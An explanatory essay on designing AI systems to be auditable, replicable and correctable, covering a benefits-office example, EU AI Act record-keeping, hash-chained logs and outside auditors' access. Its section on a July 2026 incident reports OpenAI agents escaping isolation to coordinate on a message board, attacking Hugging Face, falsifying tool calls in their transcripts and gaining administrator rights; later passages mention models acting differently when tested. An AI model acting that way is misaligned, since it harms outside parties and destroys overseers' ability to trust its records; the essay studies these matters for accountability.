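# Auditability, independent replicability and post-deployment correctability as design requirements for AI systems

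## The three requirements and the parts of an AI system they apply to

Auditability, independent replicability and post-deployment correctability are properties that lawmakers, professional bodies and researchers want developers to build into AI systems. Outsiders can examine how an auditable system reaches its decisions, and can reproduce the results of a replicable system for themselves. The people in charge of a correctable system can change, restrict or withdraw it after release, and can repair decisions it has already made. Early demands for these properties concerned programs that set prices, screened job applicants or informed criminal sentences. The demands now extend to large language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A short scoring rule can meet the requirements in full, but a large language model can perhaps meet them only in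 part.

### What an AI system consists of

The central part of an AI system is its model, a mathematical function that turns input into output using numbers called weights. To train a language model, developers start with random weights, feed the model text from the training data and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the model predicts well. Engineers do not write rules about savings, tax or grammar into the model, and whatever it has learned about a subject is spread over many weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

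The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. The model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, from the input and uses them to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Suppose the next word of a decision letter is "refuse" with probability 0.6 and "grant" with probability 0.4. With a weighted random draw, ten runs on the same file will produce about four grants. Software that always picks the most probable token would produce a refusal each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

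An AI system also includes the parts around the model. Operators write instructions, which the software places before each input. They connect tools, such as a database search or a calculator, and add filters, which are separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs. Logs record the inputs and outputs. The parts of a system often have different owners. A public office that rents a model over the internet writes the instructions and can keep its own logs, while the developer holds the weights and the training data. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), written for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, nevertheless makes the organisation that uses a system responsible for the whole of it as deployed, so the office can be responsible for weights it has never seen.

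### The requirements and their grades

An audit is a systematic examination of a system or its developer against stated claims or standards. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as the features of a system, and of the organisation around it, that make an audit possible: documents, traceable data and access to logs. They distinguish it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system works. By their definition, inspectors can audit a system that is neither transparent nor explainable, as long as they have the records and the access.

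Audits differ in what they examine. An audit of outcomes compares decisions across cases or groups, and needs little more than inputs and outputs. An audit of the process looks at how the developer chose the data, tested the system and recorded changes. An audit of the decision logic examines the computation that leads from a given input to a given output. Passing one kind of audit doesn't guarantee passing the others, since an office with perfect records can still refuse the wrong people. Who conducts the audit also matters. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as independent, partly because companies seldom publish the results.

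Replicability has grades of its own, and each answers a different doubt:

- Recomputing one decision means working out the result afresh from the rule and the facts, to check that the office applied its own rule to this person.
- Re-running means giving the same model the same input again to see whether the output recurs.
- Rebuilding means training the model again from its data, code and settings, which tests whether it came from the materials its developer names.
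- Repeating a finding means checking a claim about the system, such as its accuracy, on new data.

Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) mean the last of these when they urge developers, in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, to test on several independent, external datasets so that results are replicable. None of the first three shows that a decision was right, because an unfair rule can also give the same result every time it is recomputed. Independent replicability also requires that outsiders have the means to replicate the result themselves. An outsider who sends a question to the developer's server twice and gets the same answer still relies on the developer's assurance that the same model answered.

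Correctability covers both a system's future behaviour and its past decisions, and correcting these are separate tasks. If a fault makes a system wrongly refuse an applicant, the fault has to be repaired to protect later applicants, and the refusal has to be reversed to help the person already affected. For future behaviour, Shen and colleagues list ways to correct a released model without retraining it from scratch, including further fine-tuning and unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. They judge that much work remains, especially for systems with many interacting parts.

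Each requirement can be read strictly or by degree. On the strict reading, a system is fully auditable only if an outsider can trace every decision to the reasons that actually produced it. It is fully replicable only if outsiders can regenerate every decision, and the model itself, from materials they hold. It is fully correctable only if its operators can remove any fault without disturbing anything else, and can find every decision the fault affected. The graded reading requires only as much of each property as the stakes justify. Baeza-Yates and Matthews recommend tiers of impact, with higher demands for transparency where human life is at risk or where a system affects hiring, housing, credit or public resources. This approach is more workable but easier to abuse, because a vendor can describe a system as auditable when all it has is a log file. A claim of auditability or replicability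 is therefore of little use unless it specifies the degree.

### A benefits office, first with a rule and then with a language model

To illustrate the grades, suppose a benefits office grants aid to anyone who scores at least 4 points. Low income adds 3 points, dependants add 2, and savings subtract 4. An applicant with a low income, two children and some savings scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the office refuses her.

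An auditor can read the entire decision logic in a few seconds. Any outsider who knows the three facts can recompute the refusal on paper. If the office concludes that it has treated savings too harshly, it can change −4 to −1. The applicant's score becomes 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and she receives aid. The office can then rescore every earlier refusal in which the applicant had savings. Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant, so an auditor can also check the correction for all of them.

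| The applicant has | Savings count −4 | Savings count −1 |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0, refusal | 0, refusal |
| low income | 3, refusal | 3, refusal |
| dependants | 2, refusal | 2, refusal |
| savings | −4, refusal | −1, refusal |
| low income and dependants | 5, grant | 5, grant |
| low income and savings | −1, refusal | 2, refusal |
| dependants and savings | −2, refusal | 1, refusal |
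| all three | 1, refusal | 4, grant |

Only the last row changes, and nobody who had aid loses it. Under the old rule, nobody with savings could get aid, because they could not score above 1. Under the new rule, savings make no difference, because any two applicants who differ only in savings get the same result. If the office meant only to soften the savings test, it may not have noticed that it has abolished it. The rule is small enough that a reader can discover this from the table before the change takes effect.

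Now suppose the office replaces the rule with a rented language model. The model receives the same policy as prose instructions, along with the applicant's letter and bank statement, and returns a decision. The auditor can still read the instructions, but they are only part of the input. The computation that turns the instructions and letter into "refuse" runs through the model's weights, and it may respond to the applicant's name, her spelling or the order of the documents. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* makes the general point that systems built on explicit knowledge can clearly explain the reasoning behind their outputs, while machine-learned models may not. The auditor also can no longer rely on the eight rows, since nobody can list every possible letter. The auditor can still audit outcomes by submitting pairs of letters that differ only in the line about savings and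 counting how often the decision changes.

An outsider can no longer check the decision by recomputing it on paper. They would need the model's weights, the instructions, the exact input and the software settings, and the office itself may have only two of these. Even a faithful re-run proves less than the calculation on paper did. If the probability of refusal was 0.6, a second run could end in a grant even if nobody falsified the first.

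Correctability is weakened most, because there is no −4 to change. The office can add a sentence to the instructions telling the model to count savings less, and test whether the sentence has any effect. Or the developer can fine-tune the model, which changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. In either case, no one can draw up a table showing that nothing else changed.

Rechecking old cases also becomes statistical. If each of 1,000 previously refused files has a 0.9 probability of refusal, running them all again without any correction will produce about 100 grants. To measure a correction's effect, the office has to run each file many times with the old and new versions of the model and compare the refusal rates. It can do that only if it kept the files and still has access to the old version.

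After the replacement, the office can still document why it chose the model and how it tested it, keep every file, and let an official decide a disputed case afresh. It could also keep the points rule and use the model only to extract the three facts from the documents. A mistake would then appear in a yes-or-no entry that the applicant can see and dispute, which is one of several reasons to prefer readable models where they work well enough.

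### From professional principles to European law

Researchers called for these requirements before legislators adopted parts of them. According to Columbia University's *FATES Elaborated*, a group called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) has held annual technical workshops since 2014. The group's principles, set out by Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, include auditability: interested third parties should be able to "probe, understand, and review the behavior of the algorithm". They propose that developers offer an interface through which outsiders can query the system, make training data available where an audit needs it, and write terms of service that permit automated public audits. They also want a process by which people can fix errors in input data, training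 data and decisions, and a plan for managing the system's risks after active development ends. Replication is not one of the principles, although access to the data and to a query interface would support it.

The ACM's American and European policy bodies issued a joint statement in May 2017, whose seven principles appear in ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The statement's auditability principle is narrower than the FAT/ML version and more concrete about records. Under it, institutions should record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that they can be audited where someone suspects harm. A separate principle covers questioning and redress for people harmed by a decision. Under the statement, institutions remain responsible for what their algorithms decide even where a detailed explanation is not feasible.

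Five years later Baeza-Yates and Matthews kept the auditability principle and extended it slightly. Managers should now keep records so that the system can be audited "and results replicated", and an allegation of harm is enough to call for this, whereas the 2017 text mentioned only suspected harm. They also added a principle of maintainability, under which organisations document changes, log errors found and fixed, and retrain or replace the model where necessary. Organisations that discover a problem should state what they will do about it and when they would suspend or end the system's use. Trade secrets and privacy may justify limiting access to qualified people, but developers still have a duty to acknowledge and repair errors. This is all advice from a professional society, and Baeza-Yates and Matthews leave liability to law and public policy.

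The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes some of that advice a legal duty. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans nine practices as unacceptable, including social scoring. High-risk systems are those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications, and they are subject to the heaviest duties short of a ban. Annex III to the Act (European Union, 2024) also lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential public assistance, so the benefits office's model would be high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to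 the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product law. Systems in use before those dates are subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The Act covers the three requirements unevenly. The headings in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Explorer* include technical documentation and automatically generated logs, which support audits, and corrective actions, which support repair, but there is no separate heading for replication. Providers must also monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX* explains that these incidents include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so discrimination by a benefits system could qualify.

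Outside assessors also examine fewer systems before release than one might expect. Member states designate independent assessors, called notified bodies, and the 2026 regulation lists the categories for which these bodies can seek designation. The only Annex III entries on that list are biometric systems and emotion recognition. The provider of a benefits system would assess its own conformity, although Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as evaluating high-risk systems in fields that include social welfare.

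### Evidence about design, and the person who contests a decision

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that demanding an explanation of each output is usually the wrong response to a system whose decision logic nobody can read, such as the office's model. Whoever puts a system into use has judged it fit for its purpose. That judgement had grounds, or should have had, and overseers can demand to see them. They can ask what the requirements were and who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how the designers know that the system meets the requirements in practice. In safety-critical engineering, the answers go into an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Kroll calls this kind of knowledge intensional understanding, and pairs it with extensional understanding, which comes from measuring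 inputs, outputs and results in the world.

Kroll thinks explanations of single outputs are weak by comparison. A system that gives explanations will also explain its wrong answers, and people who tend to trust machines may find those explanations plausible. Explanations also describe one case at a time, so they miss effects on groups. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts used in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll attributes the gap to different arrest rates combined with a design requirement that a score represent the same risk for everyone.

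A hypothetical example shows how that works. A "high" rating means a 60% chance of re-arrest in both groups, and a "low" rating means a 20% chance. In group A, 60 of 100 people are rated high, and 24 of them are never re-arrested. In group B, 20 of 100 are rated high, and 8 of them are never re-arrested. Among those rated low, 32 people in A and 64 in B are never re-arrested. So of the people who are never re-arrested, 24 of 56 in group A (43%) were rated high, compared with 8 of 72 in group B (11%). A document recording the requirement and its consequences would reveal this difference, which no explanation of one person's score would show.

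Kroll extends the argument to replication. He reasons that because computers are deterministic, engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness, and that failing to do so where it matters is malpractice. This applies only partly to the benefits office, because the developer who runs the model decides whether to make it reproducible.

The argument also fits purpose-built software better than a general language model, which its developer did not design to judge benefit claims. Its main point still applies, because the office decided to use the model for this task, and an overseer can ask the office what evidence it had. Kroll concedes that the people who need design records usually cannot get them, that some developers apply learning methods to data without thinking about what the result should capture, and that nobody has yet worked out what counts as sufficiently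 responsible behaviour.

The gap is wider for the woman whom the office refused. Even if the office produces excellent records, including a test in which 97% of the model's refusals were correct, 30 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, and she cannot tell from the file whether hers is one of them. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people who cannot understand how a system works cannot meaningfully challenge its decisions, and that the operator then loses the complaints that would alert it to faults it needs to correct. EU legislators gave some weight to that concern in *Section 4* of the Act's chapter on monitoring and enforcement, which provides a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation when a high-risk system has played a part in a decision with legal effects.

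A right to an explanation helps the applicant only if the explanation gives the actual reason for the refusal. Baeza-Yates and Matthews warn against after-the-fact rationalisations and add that in some settings a wrong explanation may be worse than none. A fresh decision by an official who looks at her income, children and savings is a more dependable remedy, because the official needs only the facts of her case and does not have to understand the model. This corrects only one refusal, and the office will not know whether the same fault affected other applicants unless it records each reversal and reviews its past files.

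## Recording what a system did

The benefits office can review its past refusals only if it stored enough about each one. Under the points rule, three yes-or-no facts and the version of the rule were enough to recompute any decision. But reconstructing a language model's decision requires a record of everything that entered the computation and of what people and software did with the result.

| Item | In the benefits office | What stays open without it |
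|---|---|---|
| Input | the letter and bank statement, exactly as they reached the model | whether the page about her children was included |
| Model version | the developer's identifier for the exact weights | whether a refusal in March and a grant in April came from the same model |
| Instructions | the policy text placed before the letter, with its date | whether the sentence about savings was already there |
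| Retrieved documents | guidance or case files that the software looked up and added | whether the model worked from an outdated income limit |
| Tool calls | each request to a database or calculator, and the reply | whether a wrong income came from the model or from the tax database |
| Sampling settings | the method of picking tokens, and the starting number for any random draw | whether a second run ought to give the same answer |
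| Output | the full text, before and after filtering | whether a filter changed the decision |
| Human action | who read the draft, what they changed and when | whether an official judged the case or merely clicked "approve" |

The office can store most of this itself, but only the developer can confirm which model weights a version name refers to. If the developer updates the model and keeps the old name, the office's records will look complete even though they cover two different models.

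### Audit records and debugging logs

Most software already writes logs, which programmers read when something breaks. Tallam (2026), who works for the company Kamiwaza, explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that these logs are a poor basis for an audit because they contain whatever the programmer chose to write, often as free text, with no guarantee that they are complete or unaltered. A line such as "model call succeeded, 2.3 seconds" helps a programmer but is useless to an applicant whom the system refused. An audit record has the same fields every time, exists for every decision, and makes sense to a reader without access to the running system.

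Tallam's version includes the rules applied, the chain of people and programs that passed on the authority to act, and links to related records. The links let a reader tell whether a record is missing or nothing happened.

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, compared two kinds of record directly. One was the log of an admission controller, a program that receives a single proposed change to a computer system and admits or rejects it. The other was a "decision artifact", in which Chernov's prototype lists the options it considered, the result of each policy check and the option it chose. The test cases came from a public library of rules for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. An auditor was to answer six questions from the record alone:

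- Did the system admit the request?
- Which option did it use?
- What else did it consider?
- Why did it reject each rejected option?
- Was there an option that complied with the rules?
- Can the auditor work out the decision again and check it?

On average, the decision artifact was sufficient to answer 6.0 of the 6 questions, and the admission log was sufficient to answer 2.0 (the first and the fourth). Chernov was testing his own system with questions he had written. Two of them concern alternatives, which an admission controller never receives, so the choice of questions explains part of the gap.

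The last question has the most objective test. Chernov compared the highest-ranked option marked as having passed the policy check with the option actually chosen, and the two matched in all 10 decisions. This confirms only the final step, because they would still have matched if the prototype had wrongly marked an option as passing. The records also fall short of Chernov's own definition of a decision artifact, because they omit the circumstances at the time and include only an identifier for the original request. Records can therefore score perfectly on all six questions and still lack information needed to answer a seventh.

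### Detecting altered records

An office that keeps its own records could change an embarrassing one before an auditor arrives. Hashes make such changes detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash for a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256.

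A hash chain links each record to all the earlier ones. If r(i) is record number i and H is the hash function, the chain's value after that record is

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)).

Three records, beginning from an agreed starting value h(0), give

h(1) = H(h(0), r(1))
h(2) = H(h(1), r(2))
h(3) = H(h(2), r(3)).

As a toy example, let H(a, b) be the last two digits of 7a + b, h(0) be 0, and the records be 12, 45 and 30. Then h(1) is 12, h(2) is 29 (from 84 + 45 = 129), and h(3) is 33 (from 203 + 30 = 233). If someone changes the second record from 45 to 46, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 30 where the office has stored 29, and 40 where it has stored 33.

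The office can hide this by also replacing the stored values with 30 and 40. The chain is then consistent again, and an auditor who has only the office's copy will find nothing wrong. But if the office had already deposited the value 33 with a court or an outside auditor, they could detect the change because the chain now ends in 40. Depositing one short number each evening is enough to protect every record up to that point. The office can still rewrite records made since the last deposit without being detected.

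The toy function would be useless in practice, because someone tampering with the records could also change the third one from 30 to 23, and the chain would still end in 33. With SHA-256, finding such a substitute is computationally infeasible.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks four levels of record protection: none, append-only storage, hash chains, and digital signatures. A signature proves that the holder of a secret key signed the record, so outsiders can check it without relying on the original system. But an office that holds its own key can also sign a rewritten chain, so it still needs to lodge the latest hash elsewhere or have someone else hold the key. None of the four levels can show that a record was true when the software first wrote it.

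### Records of agents

An agent is an AI system in which the model requests actions, such as sending an email or querying a database, and software carries them out and returns the results to the model. One task can involve hundreds of steps, several agents and tools from different companies. In May 2026, researchers, officials and developers at an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore made auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Under that principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Developers should build logging that captures tool calls, results and reasoning text, and the organisations using the agents should protect the logs. Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents must keep the agents' records consistent with each other.

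Nian and colleagues break the requirement into five dimensions. Their example is an office agent that reads customer records and then discloses information by email that it should have withheld.

- Action recoverability means that the record contains each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry noting a database query without the query itself fails this test.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the record also includes retries, approvals and handovers. Perhaps a policy check blocked the agent's first email and a human approved the second.
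- Policy checkability means that a reader can determine from the record whether the action broke a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that the reader can follow an action back through tools and other agents to the person who started the task.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

They also prove a simple result about which policies can be checked from a record. If a rule requires approval before any customer data leaves the office, and the record format has no field for approvals, then nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied. Logging more events in the same format doesn't help. Before designing the record format, developers therefore need to know which rules an auditor will want to check. The result covers only rules that a machine can check, so it doesn't apply to a rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer.

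The paper sorts the mechanisms that support these dimensions into three classes: detect, enforce and recover. Developers can detect gaps by inspecting code before release, enforce rules by intercepting actions during a run, and recover what happened from surviving evidence. Nian and colleagues report one experiment on each class.

For detection, Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not measure the quality of any project's records. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

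One enforcement program sits between the model and its tools. It allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak reason not to keep such records. The program recorded which agent made a call but not always which agent or person had delegated the task, so it did not capture the whole chain of responsibility.

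The recovery experiment used text that several agents had written together and that had lost its logs, as happens when someone pastes it into a report. The method slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens each agent produces, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the matching register can look for these patterns. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that stripped out every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, which is higher than the 0% to 4% for the alternatives but too low to hold a particular agent responsible. The operator has to build in the signal before the run, and the method cannot show whether an action complied with a rule or restore an altered record.

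The researchers developed all three tools themselves and have not carried out a complete audit of any one system. The results are good evidence that the parts are feasible, but a real incident is a harder test.

### Reconstructing an incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an improvised board, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the records the investigators used.

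OpenAI supplied a copy of the main message board, whose 1.2 million entries the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agent runs, including the models' reasoning text. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

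The investigators could request more data, and doing so changed the investigation considerably. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that had only used the board. For their third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, some of which overlapped with the first set.

The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also put the main events in order, although the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate the action times, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A timestamp on every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

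The investigators could measure how much was missing only because they had two separate sources. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the set contained only a little over 90% of it, because most transcripts lacked a small part of the run. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, and the copy of the board did not include those messages.

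The integrity of the records was harder to establish. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. Every case it found was small and obvious. It found no agent that had succeeded in deleting or editing its log, but it could not rule out tampering with the logs or the board. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers that ran the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR considers serious tampering unlikely.

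Records are usually sealed to stop an operator from changing them, but here the system under investigation had tried to change them itself. Storing hashes of the transcripts on a separate machine every few minutes would have reduced the doubt about later edits. It would not have exposed entries that were false from the start, so the software that writes the record needs to run where the agent cannot reach it.

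Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using around $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented what it read. The headline counts are probably sound, since the investigators could compare the board with the transcripts. Accounts of what individual agents in the incident intended deserve less confidence, because the investigators could check only a small part of the summaries by hand.

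### Legal duties and privacy

OpenAI had kept extensive records and voluntarily let outsiders see them. The EU AI Act will make some record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one will apply to the benefits office's system from December 2027.

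Article 12 defines the content of most logs by their purpose. Logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release, according to the list reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of fields. The data-protection site datenschutz-notizen gives these as the period of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A benefits system has no such list, so its provider could comply with logs that lack several items in the table above. Article 12 also does not require a hash chain.

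Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 imposes the same minimum on deployers. The developer and the benefits office would therefore each keep part of the record, and an auditor would need both parts. If both organisations deleted their logs after six months, an applicant who learned in the eighth month that the system had a fault could no longer find out whether it had affected her. She could argue that the system's purpose required them to keep the logs for longer.

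Keeping everything for longer puts the same applicant's privacy at greater risk, because the record includes her letter and bank statement. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European data-protection law that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, redacting, and restricting access, but they have not shown which of these leaves enough detail for an audit.

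Deleting an old record can make a hash chain impossible to verify. Tallam therefore requires that an organisation keep the values needed for verification when it deletes records. The office could, for example, store each letter separately and put only its hash in the chain. It could then erase the letter when it is due for deletion and keep the hash, so that the later links can still be verified. A bare hash is unsafe for short or predictable data, since anyone could hash "savings: yes" and "savings: no" and see which one matches. The office can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing and erasing that number along with the data. After the deletion, however, nobody can reconstruct the decision. Technical design can reduce the conflict between audit and privacy, but someone still has to decide how long an applicant's right to a review should outweigh her interest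 in having her data erased.

### What a complete record leaves out

Even if the office keeps all eight items and lodges its hashes every evening, the record shows only that the model received this letter with these instructions and returned "refuse", and that an official approved the refusal. An auditor still cannot tell whether the refusal was due to the applicant's savings or her spelling. Under the points rule, the record also gave the reason, because the sum included the −4 for savings. Chernov's prototype also records the reason, because it rejects an option by applying a rule and stores that rule with the rejection.

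A language model has no such rule to store. The office could ask the developer to log every activation as well, but this would add a huge volume of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. It could keep the model's reasoning text, but that text may not include what produced the answer. Replaying the stored input could show that the refusal recurs, but the auditor still wouldn't know the reason for it.

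## What outside auditors can see

An auditor who wants to know why the model refused an applicant, or whether it refuses some groups more often than others, has to examine the system as well as its records. How much the auditor can find out depends on what the office and the developer let them use.

### Types of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes types of access by the tests each permits. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor of the benefits office could use it to submit invented letters, compare the decisions on pairs of letters that differ in one line, and try to provoke absurd decisions. A single absurd decision proves that a fault exists, but proving that there is no fault is much harder.

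If the system gets a share p of applications wrong, the probability that it gets n randomly chosen applications all right is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 0.05. An auditor who checks 3,000 applications and finds no error can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. An office that decides 200,000 applications a year could still make almost 200 wrong decisions in that time. The calculation holds only if the test applications are a fair sample of the real ones. If the system goes wrong only when an application contains one unusual phrase, the auditor will probably never test that phrase.

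Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as token probabilities. Two letters may both end in "refuse", one with a probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.95. An auditor can see this difference from the probabilities in a single run, but with black-box access would have to run each letter many times to notice it.

White-box access is permission to inspect and experiment on a system's weights and activations. It lets an auditor compute gradients, which show how much a slight increase in each input number would change the output. Without gradients, an auditor would need about 1,000 extra runs to find out which numbers in a 1,000-number input matter most, whereas one gradient computation covers them all. An attack algorithm uses the gradient to change the input in the direction that brings the system closer to failing, then computes a new gradient and repeats. Text makes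 this harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, but researchers have found approximations that work. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, were found by searching on models that anyone can download. Black-box auditors can therefore use some white-box results, but they cannot tell what a direct search on the secret model would have found.

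With white-box access, auditors can also fine-tune the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge may stay in the weights, and fine-tuning on a small number of examples can get the model to use it again. An auditor who tries this learns what could happen if the weights leaked or customers fine-tuned the model. Auditors also need white-box access to use interpretability tools, which are meant to show what the weights and activations compute.

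Developers can allow all of this without giving auditors a copy of the weights. They can let auditors run their tests remotely through an interface, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Or they can host auditors in a secure room on their premises, much as nuclear facilities admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents and staff. Auditors who have it can discover that a developer collected its data from an unrepresentative group, or that nobody acted on a problem found in an internal test. Researchers inspecting widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

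An auditor who can see only the training data or training procedure cannot determine how the finished model behaves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the same data or procedure can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. As an example of a useful procedural detail, the paper cites a formula behind Facebook's News Feed that, around 2017, counted an emotional reaction to a post five times as heavily as a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the formula in 2017 could have asked why emotional reactions counted five times as much, but would have needed the system's outputs to measure the effect.

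### The dispute over black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading AI systems had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access. They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The auditor's choice of inputs largely determines what the audit finds. The auditor cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, so an output may be harmless only because a filter worked. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations that auditors derive from inputs and outputs alone are often misleading, and a list of failures gives engineers little idea of how to fix them.

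Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She accepts that black-box auditors cannot study components separately or say how to fix a fault, but she does not consider these limits defects. In her view, auditors should determine whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find repairable problems. She says she doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

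Her strongest point is that her audits use all the historical data that companies provide or regulators demand, rather than invented inputs, so they measure how real people fared. For the benefits office, this would mean comparing thousands of actual refusals instead of guessing what a realistic letter looks like.

But an auditor who has those files has more than the black-box access that Casper and colleagues criticise, because querying the system would not produce them. The method also needs a history of use, which an unreleased model doesn't have. And past applications from ordinary people don't show what the system would do for someone trying to misuse it.

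Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They regard black-box access to the trained model as the minimum for any meaningful audit, because evidence about data or training methods doesn't establish how that particular model behaves. Queries also let auditors test situations that have not arisen yet, and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's internal design. But black-box audits cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and much of American law considers intent.

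Cen and Alur determine how much further access an audit needs by treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The test starts from a presumption, such as "this software treats men and women equally", and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. Suppose hiring software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap of 10 percentage points or more in either direction would still arise by luck about 16% of the time. If the law presumes fairness and allows a 5% risk of false alarms, the auditor cannot overturn the presumption, and the software passes.

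If the law instead presumes unfairness, the employer has to show that the true gap is below 15 points. The same 200 applicants are too few to show that either, so the software fails. With 2,000 applicants and the same percentages, the auditor could show that the gap was real, and the employer could show that it was below 15 points. Once lawmakers set the presumption and the acceptable risk of error, a statistician can work out how much evidence, and therefore how much access, the auditor needs.

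Black-box audit results may not reflect how a system behaves in practice. A model can behave differently when it detects a test, and the auditor may query a different version from the one customers use. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they describe these results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behavior in practice.

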